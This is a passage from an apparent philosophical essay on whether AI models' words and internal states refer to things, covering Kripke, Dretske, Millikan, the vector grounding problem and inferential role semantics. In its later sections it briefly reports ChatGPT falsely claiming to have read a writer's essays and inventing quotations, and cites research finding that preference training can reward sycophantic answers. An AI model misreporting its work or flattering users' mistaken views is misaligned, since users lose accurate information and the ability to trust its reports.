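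*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each of four image-processing models with the text-only model it was based on. The models answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as whether someone's elbows are higher than her hips when she stands with her hands behind her back. The models with vision scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. The best of all the models tested scored 69%, and people scored 86%. Learning from pictures therefore doesn't reliably improve how well a model answers questions about the physical world, although newer models may benefit more.

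Even a larger improvement would not show that a camera is enough. The photograph of Ollie reaches only Harnad's first step, because it preserves his shape but nothing on the laptop connects the photograph with him. Similarly, the camera in Searle's robot only gave the man inside more symbols.

Now suppose Ollie's owner fits a camera to his cat flap. She labels a few hundred pictures and trains a network to unlock the flap for him and no other cat. The network learns to recognise his markings whatever the light or the angle of his head. The system now handles a picture differently depending on whether it shows Ollie, which the laptop never did. By Harnad's standard, the network's state still means nothing, because it can't combine with other symbols to form a statement. A model trained on pictures with captions comes closer to meeting the standard, because it learns to recognise many kinds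 of things and can combine their names in sentences.

But one night the flap opens for Ollie's twin. The owner calls this a mistake, but as with Dennett's two-bitser, we could equally say that the network detects cats with those markings and got this one right. Adding more words or cameras would not settle which description is correct, and Harnad's four steps don't settle it either.

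## Pictures, names and inherited reference

The camera on the cat flap couldn't distinguish Ollie from his twin. But the photograph on the laptop is a picture of Ollie, not of the twin, and the word "Ollie" in its label is his name. The picture and the name are both about one particular cat, although the laptop can't recognise him.

### Likeness

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance doesn't explain why the photograph is a picture of Ollie. Resemblance is symmetric, so Ollie resembles the photograph as much as it resembles him, but he isn't a picture of it. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, but hardly anything represents itself. Goodman added that a painting of a castle is more like any other painting than it is like the castle.

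These points are compatible with a more modest view, that a picture represents whatever it makes us think we are looking at. Twins are a problem for this view. If Ollie has put on weight since his owner photographed him, but his twin brother hasn't, the photograph is still a picture of Ollie even though it now looks more like his brother.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines an ant crawling over sand and happening to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anything, so the line has only its likeness to him. Putnam thought most people would agree, after a little reflection, that the line doesn't depict Churchill, although a passer-by could use it as a picture of him. He thought the same would be true if the line had spelled out Churchill's name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The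 Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, add that a photograph of an ant's accidental sentence would be a photograph of the trail but would have no more meaning than the trail itself.

Likeness may still explain what kind of picture something is. Goodman pointed out that because there are no unicorns, "a picture of a unicorn" can't describe a relation between a picture and a unicorn, so it must describe a kind of picture. "A picture of a cat" can also mean just a picture that shows a cat. Looking like a cat is plausibly part of what makes something a picture of that kind, but it doesn't settle which cat, if any, the picture is of.

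### What the picture came from

The photograph is of Ollie because the light that made it came from him. If his owner sees the twin on a wall, takes him for Ollie and photographs him, she has a picture of the twin, even though she meant to photograph Ollie. A wildlife camera takes pictures of foxes with nobody there to intend anything.

But many things cause a photograph. The orange street lamp changed the colour of Ollie's bib in the picture, but we call it a picture of the animal in front of the lens, not of the lamp, perhaps because that is what people use cameras to record. The maker's purposes can also add a second subject. A still from a film about Napoleon is a photograph of an actor, and in the film it is also a picture of Napoleon.

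The maker's intention matters much more for drawings than for photographs. If Ollie's owner draws him from memory and gets the ears wrong, the drawing may look more like the neighbour's cat, but it is still a bad drawing of Ollie. Paul Grice argued in a 1957 paper that a man could learn something from a photograph of his wife with her lover even if he came across it by accident, but would learn nothing from a drawing of the same scene unless he thought that someone meant something by it.

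If someone asks an image generator such as Stable Diffusion for "a grey tabby with a white bib" and the result happens to look exactly like Ollie, it is no more a picture of him than the ant's line is of Churchill. If his owner types "my cat Ollie", his appearance still has no influence on the result, because the generator never received a picture of him. But she can use the result as a picture of him, just as she could use a drawing by an illustrator who had never seen him.

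Churchill is different, since the training pictures probably included many captioned photographs of him. Suppose someone asks only for "an old statesman with a cigar" and gets Churchill's face. It seems fair to call this a picture of Churchill, even though nobody intended one, because unlike the ant's line, it comes from his face by way of the photographs and the weights.

### A first naming and a chain

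A name doesn't look like its bearer, so philosophers once explained names by descriptions. Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* summarises Searle's version, in which "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of a list of descriptions, such as the teacher of Alexander and the most famous philosopher from Stagira. Saul Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* that people use names successfully even when their descriptions are false or fit many people. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator still refers to Cicero, although Rome had several famous orators.

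Kripke thought that a name is first given to something and then passes from speaker to speaker. For example, a woman names her new kitten Ollie. She mentions him to her sister, who mentions him to the receptionist at the vet's, who mistakenly thinks Ollie is a spaniel. When the receptionist remarks that Ollie is a lovely dog, she is still talking about the cat, and she is wrong that he is a dog.

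Kripke added the condition that someone learning a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she starts a new chain instead of continuing the one that leads back to the emperor.

This intention isn't always enough. In 1973 Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use the name as local people did, but he misunderstood them and applied it to the island it now refers to. Kripke said he was offering a better picture of how names work, not a complete theory.

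### Copies that nobody intends

The receptionist types "Ollie" into the practice's records. The software copies the name to a backup every night and a year later prints it on a reminder about Ollie's vaccinations. The copying involves no intention, so on a strict reading of Kripke's condition, the name on the reminder might refer to nobody.

Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Photocopies seem to refer without meeting this condition. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine that a page of a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier and is accidentally copied. They think "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy came from words that someone wrote about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally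 mean what the originals mean, even though the copier intends nothing. Kripke's condition makes sense for people because they can give a name they have heard to something else, such as an aardvark, which a photocopier can't do.

Even when two people share a name, a copied name can still refer to just one of them. Samuel Wheeler imagines sharing an e-mail account with his son, who is also named Samuel. Their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL", and each refers to one of them although nobody at the bank has either in mind. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's computer copied the name from it. By the same reasoning, the name that the laptop retrieves with the photograph refers to Ollie.

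### New sentences from old words

A language model is harder to place on the chain because many of its sentences are new. Some critics argue that its words can't refer to anything because it has only received text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply with a case like Kripke's. Luke thinks the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel in fact did. Luke's belief is false because it is about Peano rather than Gödel. He needn't have met either man to refer to Peano, because he belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The question is then whether a model belongs to that community too. If belonging requires an intention, Mandelkern and Linzen think it can only be a very slight one. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mandelkern and Linzen have no clear argument that models can have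 such an intention and see no clear argument that models can't.

It isn't obvious what would make a model a member of a community. Two other philosophers don't require the intention, which was meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Millière and Buckner report that Steffen Koch thinks a model's design can replace it, because engineers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training text. Jessica Pepp thinks no replacement is needed. She argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference, citing cases where people refer to something involuntarily and how well children use language.

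Wheeler objects to Koch that training uses text only as evidence of which words tend to follow which, not as sentences. Someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what Kant meant, and Wheeler thinks his meaning is equally irrelevant to training. He relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, though he is right that pretraining rewards only the prediction of text. But that doesn't rule out reference, since a photocopier responds only to light and dark patches and its copies still refer. The model also differs from the person counting "and" because it produces words rather than a number.

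Lederman and Mahowald compare two programs to explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning. The first copies single words at random from human writing. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing, because the process did nothing to fit the words together. The second program takes a sentence that someone wrote and replaces the name in it with another. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The name inherits its reference from one text, and the sentence inherits its structure from another.

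They think a language model is more like the second program. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. On this view, a model resembles a library, which passes on what people wrote without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its writings had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and print the same sentences. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to whether anyone could understand the text. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of that community's pages, and the copies would still mean what the originals meant. The example does show that a model's weights can't by themselves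 determine what its words refer to, which also depends on who wrote the training text and what they were writing about.

### Names that a model coins

Inheritance can't explain how a newly invented name refers. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had called him that, so the model couldn't have inherited the reference. In a second task, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

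Wheeler holds that a model's words refer because its designers set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers, and succeeded. He compares its words to the reading on a thermostat. His account could also cover new names, just as a thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.

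Wheeler's account also has a problem with old names. He thinks names in effect function as descriptions in a model. If nearly all the model's training text credited Peano with Gödel's proof, the best description for the name "Peano" would fit Gödel, and Kripke's objection would apply again.

Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether users or readers could supply the reference of a new name. A user who asks for a new name may intend it to refer to whoever the text describes, but the model might produce the same text from a randomly generated prompt. If readers supply the reference, it is hard to explain why they don't also supply it for accidental marks. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only before wet nights. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word. Lederman and Mahowald note that the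 problem would disappear if models had intentions, and some philosophers would accept that they do because of how they behave. Pepp suggests that a model may need only a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that coining a name requires an intention to refer to its bearer. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and means to describe the politician Paul Barras, but mistakenly gives the facts about Robespierre. They think the friend's description is about Robespierre anyway. This example is not clear-cut, because Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. Readers may settle on Robespierre partly because he is the most famous. The picture is a better example. If a drawing contains one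 rooster and one frog and the caption calls the rooster Ted, it is hard to see what else "Ted" could refer to, whatever the writer had in mind.

### Do the outputs mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think all these accounts try to explain something that doesn't exist. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with suitable intentions.
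2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. They expect most people to call her statement false, although everyone else can see that a baseball bat is stuck there. So what she meant by "bat" seems to depend on her intention. They think models can't have such intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about animals or sport. But the encoding is the same only before the first layer mixes in the surrounding words, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models do distinguish the senses of a word. A model could distinguish them without intending one of them, so the second premise could still be true.

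Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise, for people as well as machines. In their example, a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue she says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She loses the point because what she said is false. "Rats" still meant rats, though she never intended to use the word. On their account, which word a speaker utters depends on which item her brain selected from its stock of words, and on that item's history. This also covers Sita, whose brain selected the word for the animal.

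The slip shows that a sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend. It doesn't show that words could have meaning if nobody had ever intended anything, since people had been using "rats" on purpose for centuries before the quiz. But the inheritance view needs only the first point, because a model's words come from the people who have been using them on purpose.

Pronouns are harder for both sides. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." They think only a speaker's intention could settle who was wearing whose glasses, so if a model wrote this, there would be no answer. Stone and Stojnić think rules of language settle such matters. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", which sounds like a mistake about Reagan even to someone who knows that the speaker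 meant Thatcher. But they also accept that some sentences have two readings, in which "him" or "her" refers to different people, and it isn't clear what would determine the reading if no speaker did. Some of a model's sentences may therefore have no definite reference, though "Ollie lives near Bergen" does have one.

It is also hard to criticise a chatbot without assuming that its words mean something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced the claim that it was reading every word, along with made-up quotations from her work. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these statements false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that readers merely pretend that a competent speaker wrote the statements, which are false within that pretence. This answer is consistent, but it treats a sentence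 as meaningless when a model happens to repeat it exactly from its training text and as meaningful when a photocopier reproduces it. Inheritance explains both cases in the same way.

### A word can refer when the system represents nothing

Stone and Stojnić describe a program that finds relevant passages in a collection of text and joins them with simple paraphrases. Everyone would agree that the program has no mind, yet on their view its sentences keep their ordinary meanings. They distinguish the claim that a chatbot's sentences mean something from the claim that the chatbot means something by them, which they don't defend.

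The same distinction applies to the laptop. Its picture and label are about Ollie because of how they were produced, which doesn't require the laptop to have a state that represents him. When the model trained on the lighthouse sentences answers that Ollie lives near Bergen, the name refers to him because the engineers were writing about him. The name would also refer to him in a photocopy of one of their sentences, so its reference isn't evidence that the model's weights or activations are about a cat.

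Conversely, a dog that hears Ollie behind a door may well have a state that is about him, though it has no name for him and couldn't draw him.

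## Information and function

When a dog hears Ollie scratching behind a door, its brain goes into a state that it would not be in if he were elsewhere. Perhaps that is what makes the state about him. Smoke indicates fire in much the same way, whether or not anyone interprets it. Dretske built a theory of content on this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). By his definition, a signal r carries the information that some thing s has a property F when

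P(s is F | r, k) = 1, although P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. The signal has to guarantee something that would be uncertain without it.

Unlike mutual information, Dretske's strict definition specifies what a signal carries the information that. If the lamp on a cat flap is always right, green carries the information that the cat is in. If the lamp shows the right colour only nine times in ten, green doesn't carry that information. If an electrician swaps the wires on the lamp that was always right, green carries the information that the cat is out. So if green means whatever it guarantees, the rewired lamp isn't wrong when it shows green and the cat is out.

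### The frog and the pellet

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from the optic nerve of frogs and found fibres that respond when a small dark object moves into view. In a pond such an object is usually a fly, and the frog snaps at it. The frog will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, which most people would call a mistake.

Suppose the state that triggers the snap occurs a hundred times, and flies cause it 95 times and pellets five times. Then

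P(fly | state) = 0.95 and P(fly or pellet | state) = 1.

By Dretske's definition, the state carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true every time the state occurs. Lowering the required probability to 0.95 wouldn't help, because "fly or pellet" is always at least as probable as "fly". Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because logicians call a claim of the form "A or B" a disjunction. If a state can mean only what it guarantees, then what it means is always true, and misrepresentation is impossible.

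If the state means *fly* because flies cause it in normal conditions, the theory has to explain why the pond counts as normal and a laboratory where pellets are the norm doesn't. Dretske's first answer was that only what a state indicates during learning fixes its meaning. Fodor objected that the end of learning is arbitrary, and the answer is also little help with the frog, whose snapping is largely inborn.

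### Fodor's asymmetry

Fodor tried to separate mistakes from correct uses by asking which causes depend on which. In the case of the large rat that makes someone think *cat* on a dark night, the thought is still about cats if three things hold:

1. Cats cause the thought, as a matter of law.
2. Rats cause it only because cats do, so if cats stopped causing it, rats would too.
3. Cats don't cause it because rats do, so if rats stopped causing it, cats would carry on.

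Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. It requires neither an interpreter nor a history, and it can hold even for unicorns, since it may be a law that unicorns would cause the thought *unicorn* if there were any.

The main difficulty is saying what would happen if cats stopped causing the thought. If they stopped because all cats had come to look like hedgehogs, the rat would still look the way cats look now, so it would still cause the thought and the second condition would fail. If they stopped because the thinker had given the thought a different use, the rat would stop causing it too, and the condition would hold. Fodor needs the latter kind of case, but the obvious reason for preferring it is that the thought means *cat*, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

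The frog doesn't show this asymmetry. Flies and pellets both trigger its snap because they are small, dark and moving, so neither response depends on the other. Fodor accepted this and held that the frog's state is about small dark moving things, so a snap at a pellet is not a mistake.

### What selection preserved the state for

A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for doing that. Functional theories of content, also called teleosemantic theories, apply this idea to representation. On these theories, a state represents what selection or learning preserved it for indicating, or for guiding action towards, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing. Dretske's theory, on which a state can acquire a function through learning, is one example. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he required that learning give the state control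 over a movement *because* of what the state indicates.

Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish flies from small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were edible, so the same frogs snapped at both. An example from Elliott Sober partly answers this objection. A child's toy lets only the smallest balls fall through its holes, and those balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but *for* their size. Similarly, snapping at flies helped frogs survive only because flies contained food.

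Snapping at flies wouldn't have helped frogs if flies had no food value, or if they had been too pale to trigger the frog's detector. The darkness of flies and their food value therefore both help explain why frogs have the detector's state. So selection alone doesn't give the state a single content, and the three best-known functional theories assign it different ones.

Ruth Millikan explains what the state means by looking at whatever uses it. The frog's tongue and stomach act on it, and over the frog's history they have done their job only when there was food in front of the tongue. So the state means that there is food, even if it isn't a reliable sign of food. Similarly, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Millikan holds that a slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving is useful to beavers only when there is danger.

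Karen Neander looks at what produces the frog's visual state to determine what it represents. The frog's visual system can respond to an object's size, darkness and movement, but a fly's nutritional value has no effect on the retina. She concludes that the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. Much of her evidence comes from Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments on toads. He found that a toad will hunt a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignore the same strip when it moves upright. Neuroscientists explain such results by the shapes and movements that cells respond to, and Neander thinks a theory of content should fit those explanations.

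Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from a task that a system performs reliably, and came to perform because earlier successes sustained the behaviour. Either evolution or learning from feedback can sustain it, so a state can gain a function within one lifetime. The state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains success at the task. Shea also allows a system to exploit a match in structure, like that between a map and its territory. The frog's state correlates with small dark things, but that explains why frogs are well fed only because such things are food. So Shea's answer is close to Millikan's, that there is food at a certain place. Unlike her, he requires the state to carry at least some information about the food.

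| | Content of the frog's state | Lead pellet | Fly with no food value | Stray brain activity, nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | food | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| Neander | small dark moving thing | correct | correct | mistake |
| Shea | food at a certain place | mistake | mistake | mistake |

All three accounts allow for error, which pure indication didn't. We may not need to choose between them for the frog, since Neander's helps to explain how it sees and Millikan's helps to explain why snapping feeds it. The choice does matter for the camera on Ollie's cat flap, which opened for his twin. The camera was correct on Neander's account but mistaken on Millikan's. It was mistaken only because Ollie's owner needs other cats kept out, since the flap itself gains nothing from excluding them.

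### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical creatures could differ in what they think. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home and seems to greet Davidson's friends in English and write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it from houses.

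Davidson was thinking of an individual's past, but Swampman has no evolutionary history either. Millikan accepts that Swampman would have no beliefs. Many philosophers find this incredible. If Swampman reaches for a glass of water, he seems to do so because he thinks there is water in it, and a doctor who examined him would explain his movements exactly as she would have explained Davidson's.

Defenders of the historical view can reply that their theory explains how content arises in real creatures, and that an impossible coincidence is poor evidence against it. Shea's version also makes the result less extreme, because feedback begins to preserve the states that guided Swampman's hand once he has reached for a few glasses and drunk from them. It is still strange that a belief guided his tenth reach but not his first.

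Other philosophers have tried to define function without appealing to history. Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that every such theory faces a dilemma. On the simplest versions, a state's function is whatever it does now to keep its owner alive. A frog in a tank where everything that moves is a pellet gets no benefit from its detector, so on this view the detector has no function there and can't go wrong, even though it goes wrong every time.

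### Memories of things that never happened

Swampman is imaginary, but neuroscientists have put memories into real mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues used mice with an altered gene and an added virus. When the mice's food did not contain the drug doxycycline, active cells in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, made a protein that lets light switch them on. The mice explored a harmless box, A, without the drug, so the cells active there became sensitive to light. The next day, the researchers put the mice back on the drug and moved them to a different box, B, where they gave them mild electric shocks to the feet while shining light through an optical fibre to reactivate the cells that had been active in box A.

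When the mice returned to box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, they froze, which is a sign of fear. They froze more than control mice whose cells lacked the light-sensitive protein, and they did not show this fear in an unfamiliar third box. Repeating the procedure with cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, did not produce the false memory.

Those mice had visited box A and felt a shock. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), Gisella Vetere and colleagues replaced both kinds of experience with brain stimulation. They used light to activate the part of the smell system that responds to acetophenone, a chemical with a sweet, flowery smell. At the same time they stimulated one of two brain pathways, one that signals something unpleasant and one that signals a reward. Later the mice could move between acetophenone and a different smell. The mice that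 had received the unpleasant signal avoided acetophenone, and those that had received the reward signal preferred it, although none had smelled it before.

Freezing shows that a mouse fears a box, but it may not show that the mouse remembers being hurt there. Still, the fear seems to be about the box, and to be misplaced. Functional theories give a more sensible result here than the view that a state is about whatever caused it, which would make the fear partly about light from an optical fibre. Natural selection preserved the mechanism that links places with harm because it kept mice away from dangerous places. The state in Ramirez's mice links a place with harm that never occurred there, so it misrepresents the place from the moment the researchers create it.

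An inserted state can therefore have content before anything has used it, as long as it belongs to a system with a history. Similarly, the angle of a honeybee's dance shows other bees which way to fly to find flowers. Even an angle that no bee has used before indicates a direction, because selection preserved the rule that connects angles with directions. Vetere's mice had no experience of acetophenone, but their species had long used that part of the smell system. Swampman is different because no part of him has a history.

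A concept vector that researchers inject into a language model resembles the reactivated cells from box A. If training gave that vector a function that concerns cats, it could be about cats even in a text that has nothing to do with them. A random vector of the same length would have no such function. So the case depends on whether training can give a model's states functions that concern the world outside the text.

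### The vector grounding problem

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that it can, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version appeared in February 2026. They begin by separating five things that people mean by "grounding":

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about, such as "cat" with cats.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with stored sights, sounds or movements, such as "cat" with a remembered purr.
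- Relational grounding connects a word with other words, such as "cat" with "pet" and "whiskers".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word with a store of information, such as a database of facts about cats.

They think only referential grounding can solve the problem. A remembered purr is also a representation, so linking "cat" to it doesn't explain how the memory comes to be about cats. The same objection counts against Harnad's solution, which they class as sensorimotor. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives relations among words a larger role. It argues that if a model's states refer to anything, it is because people's practice of referring to things left patterns in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations.

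Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have preserved that state because carrying the information helped the system. The first condition is fairly easy for a language model to meet, because people who had seen cats wrote much of the text about cats. The model's link to cats is indirect, but so is most people's link to quarks or ancient cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model trained on text has only indirect links, while people also have direct ones.

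Their main argument for the second condition concerns fine-tuning. Developers reward a model for accurate answers, among other things, and accuracy depends on how the world is. If a state helps the model answer correctly because it carries information about Norway, and training strengthens the state for that reason, then it has the function of carrying that information. More tentatively, they think predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces, because those positions determine which moves are legal.

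The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when pretraining gives the model most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate. A frog's detector, for example, has content but can do very little. This reply is fair from anyone who already accepts a functional theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept the equivalent of Swampman, that no state of a model has content without the right history. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained model, the resulting model's states would represent nothing, even though its answers would be just as good.

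### Why cameras and bodies are not the test

On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a body for grounding, since text and the right training could be enough. Having a camera or a body doesn't guarantee grounding either. CLIP, a model from 2021, was trained to match pictures with their captions, but it's unclear that this gave any of its states the function of tracking cats rather than patterns in pictures that go with the word "cat". In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke instructions into steps and a separate system carried them out. Nothing that happened to the robot changed the language model's weights, so the robot's arm gave the model no new functions.

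Later robots are better candidates. In their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models are trained on images, language and the robot's own movements. Some of their states persist because they help the robot choose successful actions. If a robot reaches for a cup and misses, something has gone wrong by a standard that involves the cup.

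In a comment on that summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from an ordinary controller that keeps an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers adjust the controller's settings until it works, so they too preserve its states because those states guide successful behaviour. Either the oven's states have content or the two conditions leave something out. A functional theorist could accept that the oven's states have a very small amount of content, or say with Dretske that its functions come entirely from the engineers' purposes. But engineers also choose what a language model's training rewards. Anyone who gives Dretske's answer has to show that learning gives the model functions of its own, which is harder when people decide what counts as success.

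### Approved text and true text

Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, concluding that the contact with the world belongs to the people who rate a model's answers, and that the model borrows it. When developers fine-tune a model on people's ratings, the rater compares an answer with what she believes and gives it a score. Only the score reaches the model. Frogs that snapped at the wrong things went hungry, and a child who ignores the word "hot" gets burned, but a model's training preserves whatever text the raters approve of.

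Raters can approve of answers that are false. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that a goldfish forgets everything within a few seconds. They will mark down the correct answer, and training will weaken the states that produced it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view to a correct one. Where that happens, training gives a state the function of producing text that pleases raters, whatever the developers intended.

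Fine-tuning raises the same problem as the frog. Small dark things fed frogs because they were usually food, and approved answers are usually true because raters often know or check the facts. Bergen's location helps explain why the model's state survived fine-tuning if a rater looked at a map before approving the statement that Bergen is in Norway, but not if she approved it because it sounded confident. So fine-tuning might give a model's states content about the world on some subjects and not on others.

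Taking people out of the process doesn't necessarily help. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train a language model to make fewer false statements, using its own internal features that encode concepts such as factuality as the reward. But this training favours whatever the feature responds to, which may include a cautious tone as well as truth. How useful the training is as a source of content therefore depends on the content the feature already has.

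Even perfectly accurate raters would not satisfy Cojocariu, who thinks a model also lacks the right contact with its subject matter. A frog's fly detector stops responding when the fly is removed. Fires are among the remote causes of what a model learned about fire, but they don't control its states from moment to moment. Cojocariu compares a language model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. He imagines settlers who take a model there and soon use the word "outside" differently, because there is no air to breathe outside. The model keeps recommending a walk in the fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

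The example partly works against Cojocariu. A map of Earth represents Earth wherever someone carries it, and the advice is bad on Mars because it is right about Earth. Requiring constant contact also seems too strict, since a woman's belief that her brother lives in Perth is still about him after he has moved without telling her. But she has met her brother, and Cojocariu holds that a creature must encounter things in experience before its words can refer. On his view, the model has had no such encounters, and training it on pictures in bulk wouldn't provide them. If he is right, functional theories describe content in creatures already connected to the world but don't explain how that connection arises.

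Another possibility, which Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously, is that a model's states have content that matches none of our concepts, because training rewarded the model for things no animal has ever had to do. We have no ordinary word for exactly what the frog's detector picks out, and a state we label *cat* in a model may similarly track something between cats and the ways people write about them.

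### A lighthouse, a file and a pattern

Training on sentences about Ollie's lighthouse judged the model only on whether it matched the text, so it didn't give the model's weights the function of tracking where he lives. The weights would have that function if Ollie wore a tracking collar and the engineers kept retraining the model whenever its answers differed from the collar's readings. Training would then preserve weights because they carried information about the cat.

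The photograph on the laptop has no such history. The laptop keeps the file because Ollie's owner saved it, and the drive's function is only to store bits. The program that displays the picture uses the file, as Millikan requires, but it works with any valid picture file. Only the owner's use of the picture depends on the cat being Ollie.

The pattern p in the four-unit network is in the same position, since nothing it might stand for influenced whether the network kept it. The same arithmetic could still support representation in a network with a different history. Many neuroscientists think part of the hippocampus completes patterns in a similar way. Suppose a jay's brain uses such a network to find acorns it has buried, and natural selection preserved the network because it led earlier jays back to their food. If a squirrel has since dug up the acorns, the jay can recall the pattern perfectly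 and still be wrong that the acorns are there.

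## Structure and inferential role

On a functional theory, a frog's detector could be about food even if the frog had no other representations. This is less plausible for a concept such as *grandmother*. A child who says "grandmother" whenever her grandmother walks in, but doesn't connect the word with mothers, children or age, has hardly grasped the concept. On two other theories, no state has content on its own. According to inferential role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, what a concept means depends on the inferences it takes part in. According to theories of structural representation, a set of states represents part of the world when relations among the states mirror relations in that part of the world and the system uses this match.

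### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Inferential role semantics grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, explains that the theory extends use to include what a symbol does inside a brain or computer, and what it would do in situations that never arise. A physics student, for example, learns "force" together with "mass", "momentum" and Newton's other terms by solving problems with them, not from a definition that avoids those terms. The theory also suits the word "and", since anyone who infers "p and q" from p together with q, and infers p from "p and q", seems to mean *and*.

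Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes what would make an arrow mean "if … then" in a system that stores sentences. Suppose one of the sentences is

FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.

The arrow means "if … then" if the system handles this sentence in ways such as these:

- When the system also contains FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
- When it contains FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to write FELIX IS NOT A CAT.
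- When the question is whether Felix is an animal, it starts looking for FELIX IS A CAT.

The lookup table that Block described in 1981 might print "Felix is a cat" in one conversation and "Felix is an animal" in another, but it cannot infer the second from the first.

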